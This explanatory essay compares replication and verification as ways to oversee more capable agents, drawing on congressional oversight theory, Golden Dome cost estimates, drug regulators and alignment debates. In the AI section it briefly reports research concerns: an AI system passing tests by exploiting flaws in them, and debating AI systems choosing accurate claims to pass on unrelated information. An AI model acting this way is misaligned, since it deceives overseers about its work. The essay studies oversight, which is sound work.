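# Verification versus replication in overseeing more capable agents

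## What an overseer checks, and the ways of checking it

Replication and verification are two ways to oversee work by someone more expert than the overseer. Replication means redoing the work independently and comparing the results, which takes expertise close to that of whoever did it first. Verification means looking for grounds to accept or reject the work without redoing it. Political scientists have long studied the choice between them in legislatures, whose members vote on tax codes and weapons that few of them understand in detail. Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of the choice, and AI safety researchers now face it with systems that may outperform the people supervising them.

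### Delegation and abdication

A principal is a party that has the authority to do a task and hands it to another party, the agent. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) applies these terms to lawmaking. The legislature is the principal, and its agent is the ministry, bureau or committee that drafts a proposal. The legislature then either accepts the proposal or rejects it and keeps the existing policy. The overseer is whoever checks the agent's work, either the principal or someone acting for it.

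Delegation becomes abdication when the principal gives up control of the result along with the task. Lupia and McCubbins use two conditions to tell them apart. One is that the principal knows enough to tell whether the agent's proposal would leave her better off than the existing policy. The other is that the proposal that is best for the agent is also best for her. If both hold, she gets the policy she would have written herself had she known everything the agent knows. If only one holds, she may miss a good policy but ends up no worse off than before. If neither holds, delegation can turn into abdication, because she may accept a proposal that harms her.

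A principal can judge a proposal while knowing much less than the agent does. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the principal prefers whichever policy is nearer her ideal point *P*. If the existing policy *sq* is above *P*, a proposal is better exactly when it falls between *sq* − 2(*sq* − *P*) and *sq*. For example, if her ideal point is 0.4 and the existing policy is 0.7, any proposal between 0.1 and 0.7 is an improvement. The principal has to know whether the proposal falls inside that range, but she doesn't need to know its exact position or be able to draft a better one.

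She can learn this much, they argue, by acquiring the agent's expertise, by asking the agent, or by asking an informed third party. The expertise may take years to acquire, and anyone she asks may have reasons to deceive her. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins distinguishes agency losses from agency costs. Agency losses are what the principal loses when the agent chooses something other than what she would have wanted, and agency costs are the costs of employing, managing and watching the agent. Closer oversight raises the costs in order to reduce the losses, so a very thorough check can add more to the costs than it takes off the losses. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue in *The Logic of Delegation* that the outcome of delegation by Congress depends more on how well Congress delegates than on how much authority it hands over. They were answering a view, once held by many political scientists,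 that such delegation always ended in abdication.

### A weapons estimate before Congress

Suppose a defence ministry asks a legislature to fund a new weapon and supplies a cost estimate prepared by its own staff. The staff know the technology, the contractors and the assumptions behind each figure, and they usually want the programme to go ahead. The legislators, who know much less, have to vote on the funding.

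In the United States, Congress has expert bodies of its own to help:

- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and evaluates their programmes. A statute requires it to review major weapons every year, and for GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) its staff examined 104 of the costliest, using programme documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials.
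- The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, estimates what proposed laws would cost and analyses budgetary and economic questions. Its analysts also assess the cost-effectiveness of defence programmes.
- The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees and writes background reports on law and policy. It does not audit agencies.
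- The Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995 after Congress withdrew its funding, analysed scientific and technical issues for committees and produced about 750 studies. GAO now has a team for technology assessment.

Two of these figures are available for Golden Dome, the nationwide missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in April 2026 that deploying it would cost $185 billion over the next decade, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). A month later, CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system that would do what the president's order describes would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

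### Five ways to check the figure

**Rebuilding the estimate** is replication. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* calls it an independent cost estimate. A team outside the programme's chain of command makes its own estimate from the same detailed technical information the programme office used, usually covering the system's whole life from development to disposal, and then reconciles its figures with the original ones. The work usually needs a large team and can take many months, as the first estimate did. The reconciliation should show where any difference in the totals comes from. Agreement gives the legislature good but imperfect evidence that the estimate is right, since both teams will be wrong if the technical description they share is wrong.

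**An overseer can examine a sample of the inputs.** An estimate for a warship may have thousands of entries for labour, steel, electronics and other items. In a spot check, an auditor can draw, say, fifty of them at random and trace each one back to a contract, a price list or a shipyard record. Audits, which are examinations of records, methods or results by someone independent of the agent, often rely on spot checks. GAO also describes the independent cost assessment, a lighter exercise than the full rebuild, in which a small group evaluates an existing estimate and usually leaves out part of the programme's life.

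An overseer can learn a lot by examining work selectively. GAO's *Assessing the Reliability of a Cost Estimate* describes an audit of the $11.4 billion the Navy had budgeted for its second Ford-class aircraft carrier. The auditors checked the Navy's estimate against a list of good practices instead of producing their own estimate. They found that the Navy's estimators had been optimistic about labour hours, had not used timely data, had documented little of the support for their cost model's inputs, and had no analysis to back up the savings they expected over the first ship. The auditors concluded that $11.4 billion was probably too little, though findings like these establish the direction of an error more easily than its size.

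An overseer can compare an estimate with a rival's. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published his own projection for Golden Dome before CBO did. Defense One (2026) found the two fairly close, at roughly $1 trillion over two decades from Harrison and $1.2 trillion from CBO. But the estimates agree less closely than their totals do, because Harrison's $1 trillion would buy enough interceptors in space to stop five missiles, while CBO's analysts thought about $730 billion would buy enough to stop about ten.

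Guetlein has answered that CBO assumed old technology and the wrong design, which leaves legislators to judge between experts. This procedure is called adversarial review when the rival expert is rewarded for finding faults and the overseer judges the dispute. A judge without training in cost analysis can make some progress using arithmetic. CBO attributes about 60 per cent of its total to the interceptors in space, which Guetlein has admitted may prove unaffordable. Without them, about $480 billion remains, more than two and a half times his figure. Dropping the interceptors therefore cannot account for the whole gap, though the longer period in CBO's estimate explains some of the rest.

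**An overseer can wait for complaints.** A contractor who lost the bid, or an armed service whose budget would have to cover an overrun, may spot a false figure and have good reason to report it. McCubbins and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz named this fire-alarm oversight, in contrast to police-patrol oversight, in which the overseer looks for problems through routine inspections. It takes little effort from legislators, but someone outside has to know enough about the assumptions to object to them. Breaking Defense reported in August 2026 that even members of Congress from both parties could not find out which weapons Golden Dome would include, what areas it would cover or which budgets would pay for it.

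**An overseer can compare the estimate with the actual cost without knowing how to price a ship.** The first Ford-class carrier was supposed to cost $10.5 billion to build, and by 2017 the figure had reached $12.9 billion, nearly 23 per cent more. The Navy had also cut back the capabilities it had promised, so the percentage understates how far off the estimate was. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes have consistently exceeded their estimates since 1990. But major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and by then the money has been spent. The comparison is more useful when the same office submits its next estimate. GAO's auditors used the first carrier's record this way when they judged the budget for the second.

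### Expertise, replication and verification

Having the agent's expertise, redoing a piece of its work, and checking that piece are three different things, as CBO's part in the Golden Dome dispute shows. CBO's analysts know how to price missile defences, but they could not replicate the Pentagon's estimate because they lacked the inputs. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security work, said in August 2026 that the programme office had turned down repeated requests for a briefing, and that he knew "nothing about what they're actually building". His analysts instead produced an estimate for a notional system, which they worked out from the text of the president's order. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that the programme office eventually briefed them, five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September.

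A principal can also obtain a replication without having the expertise to do it. If a legislature pays a consulting firm to redo a shipbuilding estimate, its members know no more about shipbuilding than before, and they must also judge the honesty and competence of a second agent.

McCubbins argues that legislators "need not master the technical details" to oversee an agency effectively, as long as they have enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whether the agency is serving their interests. A member of a budget committee can notice that an estimate leaves out the cost of disposal, or that the same office's last three estimates were all a fifth too low. Other checks require more expertise, such as recognising that a figure for labour hours is optimistic. That takes someone who has seen what shipyards achieve and so has a fair part of the estimator's knowledge. The expertise needed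 for verification therefore ranges from almost none to nearly as much as replication requires.

### The answer, the procedure and the question

An overseer can check whether the agent's answer is correct, whether the agent followed a sound procedure, and whether it answered the right question. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the others.

The correctness of a cost estimate is the hardest thing to establish in advance, because the true cost does not exist until the money has been spent. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort on procedure. GAO's auditors rate how comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible an estimate is, basing each rating on a set of more specific practices. A credible estimate has a sensitivity analysis (how far the total moves when one assumption changes), a risk analysis, cross-checks on the method and a comparison with an independent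 estimate. The Navy's estimate for its second carrier substantially met the standard for comprehensiveness but only partially met the other three. Good ratings do not guarantee a correct estimate, since a careful estimator can be badly wrong if the technology turns out to be harder than anyone expected, and a careless one can be right by luck.

The argument over Golden Dome's cost is largely about which system to price. Guetlein told an audience in August that CBO's analysts were "not estimating what we are building". Mosher agreed, saying that their task was to price the executive order, and he thought it unlikely that a briefing would change the result. Both totals could therefore be correct. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) quotes Harrison, who thought the gap could mean only that the administration was not building what the order described.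 CBO's analysts noted that the Pentagon's figure seems to cover a shorter period, and that the Pentagon might be planning a more limited system, or expecting other accounts to pay for part of it, or both. Theirs is the better reading of the evidence so far, because the full design is still not public. At the September hearing, Senator Angus King said that coverage of the whole country looked unlikely given the various estimates, and he wanted to know who would have protection and who would not, which even perfect arithmetic in both estimates would not have told him.

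### Why the problem arises for AI

When a person gives an AI system a task, the system is the agent and the person is the principal. Researchers call the difference in ability between overseer and agent on the task under review the capability gap. Congress could close this gap in the case of Golden Dome. It can hire people as skilled as the Pentagon's estimators, but is limited by money, time and access to information. If an AI system outperforms every available person at a task, there is nobody equally skilled to hire. The overseer could have a second AI system redo the work, but would then have to decide whether to trust the second system.

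Research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation being assessed. The distinction between answer, procedure and question also applies here. A program written by an AI system may pass every test because the system found a flaw in the tests, or it may do exactly what the instructions said and be useless to the person who wrote them. Holland and colleagues also note that in debate, where rival AI systems argue before a weaker judge, a system can win with accurate claims and still choose them to pass on information unrelated to the question.

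There are three main positions on how to oversee a more capable agent, whether an agency or a machine. The first is to match the agent's expertise by building up staff or tools that can redo its work. The second is to rely on incentives and informants, which means the overseer must learn who has reason to tell the truth. The third comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations require. Its proponents design protocols in which a prover has to support its claim in a form that a much weaker verifier can check.

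## The case for matching the agent's expertise

People who hold the first position think an overseer should be able to do the agent's work, or at least enough of it to recognise when it is done well. They point out that audits, complaints and expert disputes all depend on information, and that the agent usually controls most of it. An overseer who knows much less than the agent ends up judging it by facts that the agent selected.

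### Officials and amateurs

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of the problem in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, where he wrote that a politician in charge of trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was as true of an absolute monarch as of an elected parliament. Outsiders can acquire the officials' technical training, but officials also know what is in the files and keep it secret. In a 1918 essay on the German parliament, Weber proposed a right of inquiry that would let members question experts under oath with the officials present, so that parliament could get the facts without depending on the officials' goodwill. He did not propose that parliament build a second civil service.

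William Niskanen, an economist and former Pentagon analyst, modeled the problem in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, an agency wants the largest budget it can get. It knows how much the legislature values its output, and only the agency knows what that output costs. It makes the legislature an all-or-nothing offer of a set amount of output for a set budget.

Suppose a legislature values *n* patrol boats at 20*n* − *n*² million dollars, so each boat is worth a little less than the one before, and each boat costs $12 million. The legislature would do best with four boats, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million. The agency instead offers eight boats for $96 million. The legislature has no reason to refuse, because eight boats are worth $96 million to it, but it loses the $16 million it would have gained from buying four. With value and cost curves of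 this form, an agency that only has to cover its costs always produces twice the best amount.

A legislature with its own cost analysts could learn that a boat costs $12 million and ask for four. The political scientists Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature without this expertise could instead keep quiet about how much it valued the output and make the agency quote its prices first. Niskanen's result depends on both the agency's private knowledge of costs and its power to make the only offer.

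Outside the model, an agency can use its information to set the terms of its own review. Its staff gather most of the data on a programme while running it. They decide which options to put before the legislature, so a cheaper one may never reach a committee. They also choose the measures of success, report the results, and supply the evidence legislators ask for. If an outsider objects, officials can answer that the critic hasn't seen the real design, as General Guetlein did in response to CBO's Golden Dome estimate.

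### Congress hires its own estimators

Before 1974, Congress relied on the president's Office of Management and Budget for figures on the budget as a whole. This became hard to tolerate under President Nixon, who refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated and accused it of being unable to control spending. Congress could hardly dispute the budget with the executive using only the executive's numbers. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricted the president's power to withhold money, created a budget committee in each chamber and set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to supply the committees with figures.

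CBO opened in 1975 under the economist Alice Rivlin and soon contradicted presidents of both parties. In 1977 its analysts concluded that President Carter's energy plan would save less oil than his administration claimed, which annoyed the Democrats who controlled Congress. In 1994 President Clinton's officials said his health plan would cut the deficit by about $59 billion over six years, while CBO estimated that it would add about $74 billion. The plan failed for many reasons, so nobody can say how many votes the estimate changed, but CBO's effect on procedure is easier to see. To end a government shutdown in November 1995, Clinton and a Republican Congress committed to balancing the budget by 2002 as estimated by CBO, so the executive no longer had a monopoly on the official figures.

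Estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) have not been much more accurate than rival estimates. In reviews of its own economic forecasts since 1976, CBO found them about as good as the administration's. Congress benefits instead because CBO's analysts have no programme to defend, and because a president's officials must expect someone to redo their calculations.

CBO closes only part of the gap Weber described, because it still needs the executive's files. The 1974 act authorises CBO's director to obtain data directly from agencies, but the Golden Dome programme office kept CBO's analysts waiting for months.

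### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress chose a lighter arrangement for science and technology. It authorised the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and first funded it for the 1974 fiscal year. A board of six members from each party, half senators and half representatives, oversaw the office. When it closed, OTA had a budget of $21.9 million and a legal limit of 143 full-time staff, far too few to repeat the work of federal laboratories and agencies.

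OTA mostly brought together the knowledge of outside experts. A committee would request a study, and a small team would spend a year or more on it. The team commissioned papers, consulted a panel from universities, industry and interest groups, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report usually set out options without recommending one. When the Reagan administration wanted to give more federal employees polygraph tests, for example, OTA's staff ran no trials of their own but reviewed the existing research, and found little support for using the tests to screen people.

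Some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closer to replication. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for OTA on Reagan's proposed space-based missile defence. Carter had access to classified material and worked through the physics of each proposed weapon. He concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon's missile defence office asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it.

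Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and withdrew OTA's funding the next year. Critics called the agency wasteful, biased against Republicans and a duplicate of work done elsewhere in government. Any overseer that employs its own experts can expect to be accused of duplication, because those experts study questions that others have already answered. The criticism applied less to OTA than it would have to CBO, since OTA seldom redid anyone's calculations. OTA's record is therefore weak evidence for replication, and better evidence for keeping a few people on the overseer's staff who know enough to choose outside experts and ask them sensible questions.

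### Two drug regulators

Medicines allow a closer comparison, because regulators in the United States and Europe often judge the same trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to submit electronic data on each patient in a standard format. Its statisticians rerun the company's main analyses and try others, for instance by changing how they account for patients who dropped out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies more on the analyses in the company's own reports. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, applicants currently send the agency summaries or long listings of patients in PDF files, which are hard to analyse. European regulators can ask for the underlying data but don't routinely receive them.

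If re-analysis often changed the outcome, the EMA and FDA should often disagree. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020), by a team from both agencies, compared decisions on 107 applications and found that the agencies agreed on more than 90 per cent. When they disagreed, it was most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the company had given them different clinical data.

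This suggests that re-analysis rarely decides whether a new drug reaches the market, but the comparison has two weaknesses. A company that applies to both agencies knows that the FDA will rerun its analyses, so it has reason to get them right before applying to either, and European patients may benefit from the FDA's checks. Kashoki and colleagues also compared whole agencies, which differ in laws and procedures as well as in access to data.

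Redoing the work does not always settle an argument either. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, re-examined patient files from a large trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. He concluded that the people running the trial had handled heart problems in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA restricted the drug's use and required an independent team to reassess the same trial's outcomes. That team's results were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. The FDA, which habitually re-analyses trial data, had made a milder decision than the European agency, which recommended suspending the drug altogether in 2010.

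EMA has been piloting the American practice since September 2022, with companies volunteering their patient-level data. It planned for about ten applications over two or three years. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports on the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83 per cent of respondents saw some added value in having the data when the application arrived. They reported that assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and that the data were most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. Among those asked about inspections of trial sites, 93 per cent thought the data could help, for example by identifying sites to visit earlier. These are opinions from people who took part in five cases, and they do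 not establish that the data changed any decision.

Participants also found that regulators needed more people trained in statistical programming, biostatistics and modelling how drugs act in the body, and that few understood the standard formats for trial data. Access to the files was of limited use without this training, which is the opposite of CBO's problem with Golden Dome.

The pilot is still open. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026) states that EMA had selected thirteen applications by December 2025, and its foreword describes the pilot as successful. The European Commission's proposed pharmaceutical legislation would have companies submit patient-level data routinely with each new application. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) estimated that the legislation would take effect in 2028 or later and scheduled a follow-up report on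 the pilot for the last quarter of 2026.

### A buyer who doesn't know what to ask

Legislators and regulators know roughly what they want from an agent, but John Wentworth considers a buyer who may not. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) he argues against having AI systems solve that problem for us. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client takes this to mean that it can be done in principle.

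A client like this may ask for something incoherent, or misunderstand the answer. She may also hire the wrong person, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth cites the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that a company run by people without taste cannot fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, since nobody there can recognise one. Similarly, if the people who rate an AI system's answers during training cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation, they will reward both.

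The third failure makes the other two hard to repair. People normally improve a product by noticing what went wrong and fixing it, but a client who can't see that the work is bad doesn't know what to fix, so repeated revisions can leave the problems in place.

Wentworth illustrates this with a deliberately crude case. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed, and the model only continues the text the way such text usually continues. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their manager decides to trust the answer. The inspection was sound, but nobody had asked whether the answer had anything to do with the plan's actual consequences. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

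He doesn't think better software would solve the problem, because its designer would need to know which mistakes to guard against. He advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment first. This helps even before they match the agent's expertise, since a client who knows somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more mistakes. His advice demands less than replication does, so it is easier to defend.

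One objection is that people often buy expert work they cannot check. Few patients could judge a surgeon's technique, yet most operations are worth having. Wentworth answers that such purchases succeed mainly when the work is fairly standardised and other experts can recognise a bad job, as doctors can with one another. This concedes a good deal to the other positions, because other experts protect the buyer, rather than the buyer's own knowledge. Such purchases are also a poor guide to new research, where experts may have no settled standard to apply. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay objected that he had not addressed the main hope of people who want to outsource the work, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it.

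### The air-conditioner dispute

Wentworth had earlier given an everyday example of bad work surviving, a portable air conditioner that was then the top-rated new model on Amazon. It draws in room air, moves heat from one part of that air to the other, returns the cooler part to the room and blows the hotter part out of the window through a single hose. Because this removes air from the room, warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would avoid this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away.

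Wentworth argued that buyers notice the cold air in front of them and don't blame the air conditioner for warm air elsewhere in the house. Manufacturers therefore gain little by adding a hose, even though he estimated that it would cost at most $20 on a machine selling for $300 to $500. In *Preregistration* (2022), he explained why alignment researchers were arguing about this. If serious flaws often go unnoticed, those in AI may too, and people need deep understanding to find them. If buyers and institutions usually notice and fix such flaws, small improvements to existing institutions look more promising.

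Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought the flaw was modest. (The two also disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it.) Each unit of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures. The outdoor air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. So the share of the cooling lost is roughly

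(*T*outside − *T*inside) / (*T*exhaust − *T*inside).

At 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 130°F at the exhaust, the loss is 20 per cent. Christiano forecast a slightly higher loss of 25 to 30 per cent, which meant a second hose would increase the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors by 33 to 43 per cent. Wentworth was about 90 per cent confident that the increase would be at least 50 per cent, and his median guess was that the difference would double.

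The published evidence was less helpful than it looked. The official efficiency rating accounted for the leak, but gave 80 per cent of the weight to conditions in which it was only 3°F warmer outside than inside, when a leak hardly matters. Wirecutter's product reviewers found little difference between the two arrangements, but they measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine.

Wentworth then attached a cardboard second hose to his own unit and hung thermometers around a bedroom. He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that both forecasts were wrong. On the measure he had chosen in advance, the second hose improved the result by 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent on high.

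But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, which suggested that the measure included cooling the air conditioner hadn't done. Wentworth therefore compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. On high fan, one hose had cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He rightly warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data. He also took the reading with the machine off in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Allowing for that by subtracting 13.1°F from each indoor–outdoor difference reduces the gain from the second hose to a little over 60 per cent on high fan and 28 per cent on low fan. The second hose probably helps a good deal, but the test doesn't establish that it doubles the cooling.

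Even a doubling would not settle the claim about buyers. One commenter, who had designed consumer products, pointed out that one hose had cooled the bedroom to about 66°F, which was all most people would want. Customers who cared could already buy two-hose models. The commenter also thought that packaging, price and customers' dislike of complicated products might explain the missing hose. Wentworth replied that the maker could ship a $20 hose separately. Neither side ran the direct test, which would be to explain the leak to buyers and see how many then chose a second hose. The example is good evidence that a popular product can have a sizeable flaw that its buyers overlook, and weaker evidence that they would pay to remove it. It can't show how common such flaws are, because Wentworth acknowledged that he picked it to suit his case.

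He later made the claim more general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it bad in ways that he had missed and would have paid to avoid. A commenter reported mostly finding virtues when researching popular products. The commenter added that buyers don't have nearly enough time to find every possible improvement, and may do well to defer to others.

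### What it costs to redo the work

The main difficulty with matching the agent's expertise is that a principal delegates to save effort, and redoing all the work takes that effort anyway. Suppose a task costs $100,000, redoing it costs the same, and the agent makes a serious mistake one time in twenty. Even if replication catches every mistake, it is worth the money only if a mistake would cost more than $2 million. Below that figure, the agency costs that McCubbins described exceed the expected losses they prevent.

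Some tasks have stakes far above any such threshold. The Congressional Budget Office costs around $70 million a year, about 0.001% of federal spending, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a very small proportion of bad decisions.

An overseer can also redo only the cheap part of the work. The FDA's statisticians reanalyse a trial's data without recruiting new patients, which accounts for most of a trial's cost. This checks the analysis cheaply, but if the investigators recorded the wrong symptoms, a second analysis of the same records may repeat the error.

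EMA recommended investigating another selective system, in which every application would get simple summaries and charts of the data, and some would get a deeper analysis. Psarelli suggested complex applications and those from uncooperative companies as candidates for the deeper analysis. This would save statisticians' scarce time, but someone would have to decide which applications look suspicious before anyone has reanalysed them. Replication would then depend on a less laborious form of verification to select the applications, and one with an error that looks ordinary may never be reanalysed.

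Wentworth's version avoids most of the repeated effort. Someone who has learned a field can use the knowledge on many pieces of work, though it fades or goes out of date without practice. Most of the effort goes into acquiring it, and people may not be able to acquire enough for the task he cares about most. He wrote in 2023 that people would probably not understand very well how to align AI systems much smarter than themselves, because they had no such systems to experiment on and would probably get them too late. He still thought that working toward a partial understanding was the best use of effort.

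## The case for relying on incentives and informants

People who favour relying on incentives and informants think an overseer should learn what the people around the agent stand to gain or lose, and use that to decide whom to believe and where to look. For example, a legislator who cannot estimate what a warship should cost can still understand why a shipyard that lost the contract would want to expose the winner's overruns. This approach requires much less technical knowledge than replication, but the overseer has to judge motives well.

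### Police patrols and fire alarms

By the early 1980s many political scientists believed that Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. Some thought policy had become too complicated for members to supervise, and others blamed the way Congress scatters authority among its committees. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics had looked for only one kind of oversight. Congress conducts police patrols when it reads documents, commissions studies, observes work in the field and holds hearings. It relies on fire alarms when it sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain, for example by giving them access to information or the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court.

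McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and so seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol takes up a member's time and may find only violations that no voter cares about. A complaint directs her to a violation that has already upset somebody, who will be grateful if she fixes it. The people complaining also do most of the work of finding it. Statutes tend to have vague goals, so an inspector may not recognise a violation until someone claims to have been harmed by it. Magazinnik's summary of the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process* is that members have good reason to monitor agencies because doing so helps them and takes almost no effort.

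This explains how a Congress that holds few hearings could still be in control. But a Congress that neglected oversight would look much the same from outside, since it would also hold few hearings and go long periods without intervening.

### When to believe an alarm

Ten years later, Arthur Lupia and McCubbins objected in *Learning from Oversight* (1994) that some scholars had assumed agencies would use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others had assumed oversight would prevent this. The second criticism applied to McCubbins's own earlier work. A complaint is useful to a legislator only if she has some reason to believe it, and people complain for their own purposes.

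A legislator can avoid abdication by choosing an agent who shares her preferences or by learning enough to judge the proposal. Lupia and McCubbins think screening agents for shared preferences is often hard to do well, and most of their analysis concerns when she can learn from someone else.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models patrols and alarms in a single game. An agency has proposed a change to an existing policy. An informant who knows what the change would do tells the legislator that it is better or worse for her than the existing policy. With probability *v*, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an informant who lied incurs a penalty *t*. The legislator can then spend resources to inspect the proposal herself before accepting or rejecting it. She may not know what the informant wants. How much she can learn from him depends on four conditions.

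A legislator can learn something about a proposal if she can see that it was costly to make. If an agency spends $100 to make a proposal, the change must be worth at least $100 to it. Take the earlier example in which policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, the existing policy is 0.7 and the legislator's ideal is 0.4. If making a proposal costs an agency as much as a move of 0.1 is worth to it, it won't propose anything between 0.6 and 0.8. When the agency does make a proposal, the legislator therefore knows that it would move the policy by at least 0.1, but not whether she would like the change.

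An informant who can be penalized for lying will lie only if he expects to gain more than *t* × *v*, the penalty multiplied by the chance that a verifier appears. Suppose the penalty is 0.4, in the same units as the policies, and a verifier appears a quarter of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.1. If the informant says the proposal is better for the legislator, she can rule out anything between 0.7 and 0.8, because nobody would gain more than 0.1 if such a proposal passed. But he might be lying about a proposal of 0.95. The penalty therefore rules out only small lies, and the large ones would harm her most. Lupia and McCubbins are right that even a modest penalty lets her learn something, but it may not be what she most needs to know. Penalties also work only if the informant has something to lose, which is easier to establish for a lobbyist than for an AI system.

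The legislator should give the informant's word more weight the more likely it is that he wants the same outcome as she does. If she is certain that he does, she can treat what he says as true, but if she is certain that he wants the opposite and nothing else restrains him, she should ignore him. This approach is risky if she is a poor judge of who shares her preferences.

A verifier sometimes gives the legislator the truth directly, and the chance of verification makes the informant more careful. But the verifier must be credible too. He must have given something up to act, face a penalty himself, or be known to want the opposite of what the informant wants. Lupia and McCubbins therefore recommend encouraging competition between informants who have opposed interests and would enjoy damaging each other's reputations.

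Except in extreme cases, none of these four conditions is necessary or sufficient for the legislator to learn something. If all four are absent, she can learn nothing from informants and has to either inspect the work herself or accept that she has lost control of it.

### An informant who sometimes lies

In an example from Lupia and McCubbins, a legislator knows that an agency has proposed either X or Y, but not which. Her informant knows which. He receives $19 if X passes, $24 if Y passes and $11 if she rejects the proposal, and lying costs him $10. She knows all these figures. Suppose he expects her to follow his advice.

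When a proposal would harm her, he earns $11 by telling the truth. If the proposal is X, lying would get it passed but leave him with only $9 after the penalty, so he tells the truth. If it is Y, lying leaves him with $14, so he lies. He therefore endorses a harmful proposal only when it is Y.

How useful this is to the legislator depends on what she already knows about X and Y. If X would harm her and Y would help her, the informant is perfectly reliable, because he admits that X is bad and truthfully endorses Y. If X would help her and Y would harm her, he endorses both, and she learns nothing. If she knows that both would harm her, she should say no without consulting him. So the same $10 penalty can make an informant completely informative or useless. A penalty above $13, the difference between $24 and $11, would stop him lying in every case. If a verifier exposed only half of all lies,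 the penalty would have to exceed $26.

### How legislatures create the conditions

Some of these conditions arise from procedures that legislatures adopted for other reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to announce a planned rule, invite comments and expose a draft to criticism, all of which takes staff time. The original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 went further, requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to design testing requirements for a chemical before regulating it. An agency that goes to this trouble shows that it cares about the result. But Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge that making action more burdensome also discourages it, and that a large enough burden amounts to not delegating at all.

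Lobbyists face a penalty for lying to members of Congress because thousands of groups compete for a few minutes of a member's time, and a lobbyist who misleads her may not get another appointment. Congress also has its own verifiers, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Lupia and McCubbins compared legislators' access to potential verifiers in three countries. They thought members of the US Congress were best placed, since the two chambers, the president and rival committees all have reasons to contradict one another. Japanese legislators had fewer such sources, though the long-governing Liberal Democrats had internal policy committees that reviewed bills before they reached the floor. British backbenchers had the fewest, and also the least freedom to act on what they learned, because their party controlled their nomination and punished dissent, while American candidates were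 nominated in primary elections.

The comparison is suggestive, but it counts institutions without measuring what legislators learned from them. It also omits the select committees that Britain's House of Commons set up in 1979 to examine each government department.

### How often to audit, and how well

Lupia and McCubbins observe that the force of a penalty for lying depends on the chance of catching a liar, multiplied by the chance of punishing him once caught and by the size of the penalty. Similar reasoning shows when audits will deter an agent from breaking a rule.

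Suppose an agent would gain *g* by breaking the rule. The overseer audits a share *p* of cases, chosen at random. An auditor who examines a faulty case spots the fault with probability *d*, and the agent then pays a penalty *F*. An agent who breaks the rule therefore expects to pay *p* × *d* × *F*. If he cares only about his expected gain, he complies when

*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

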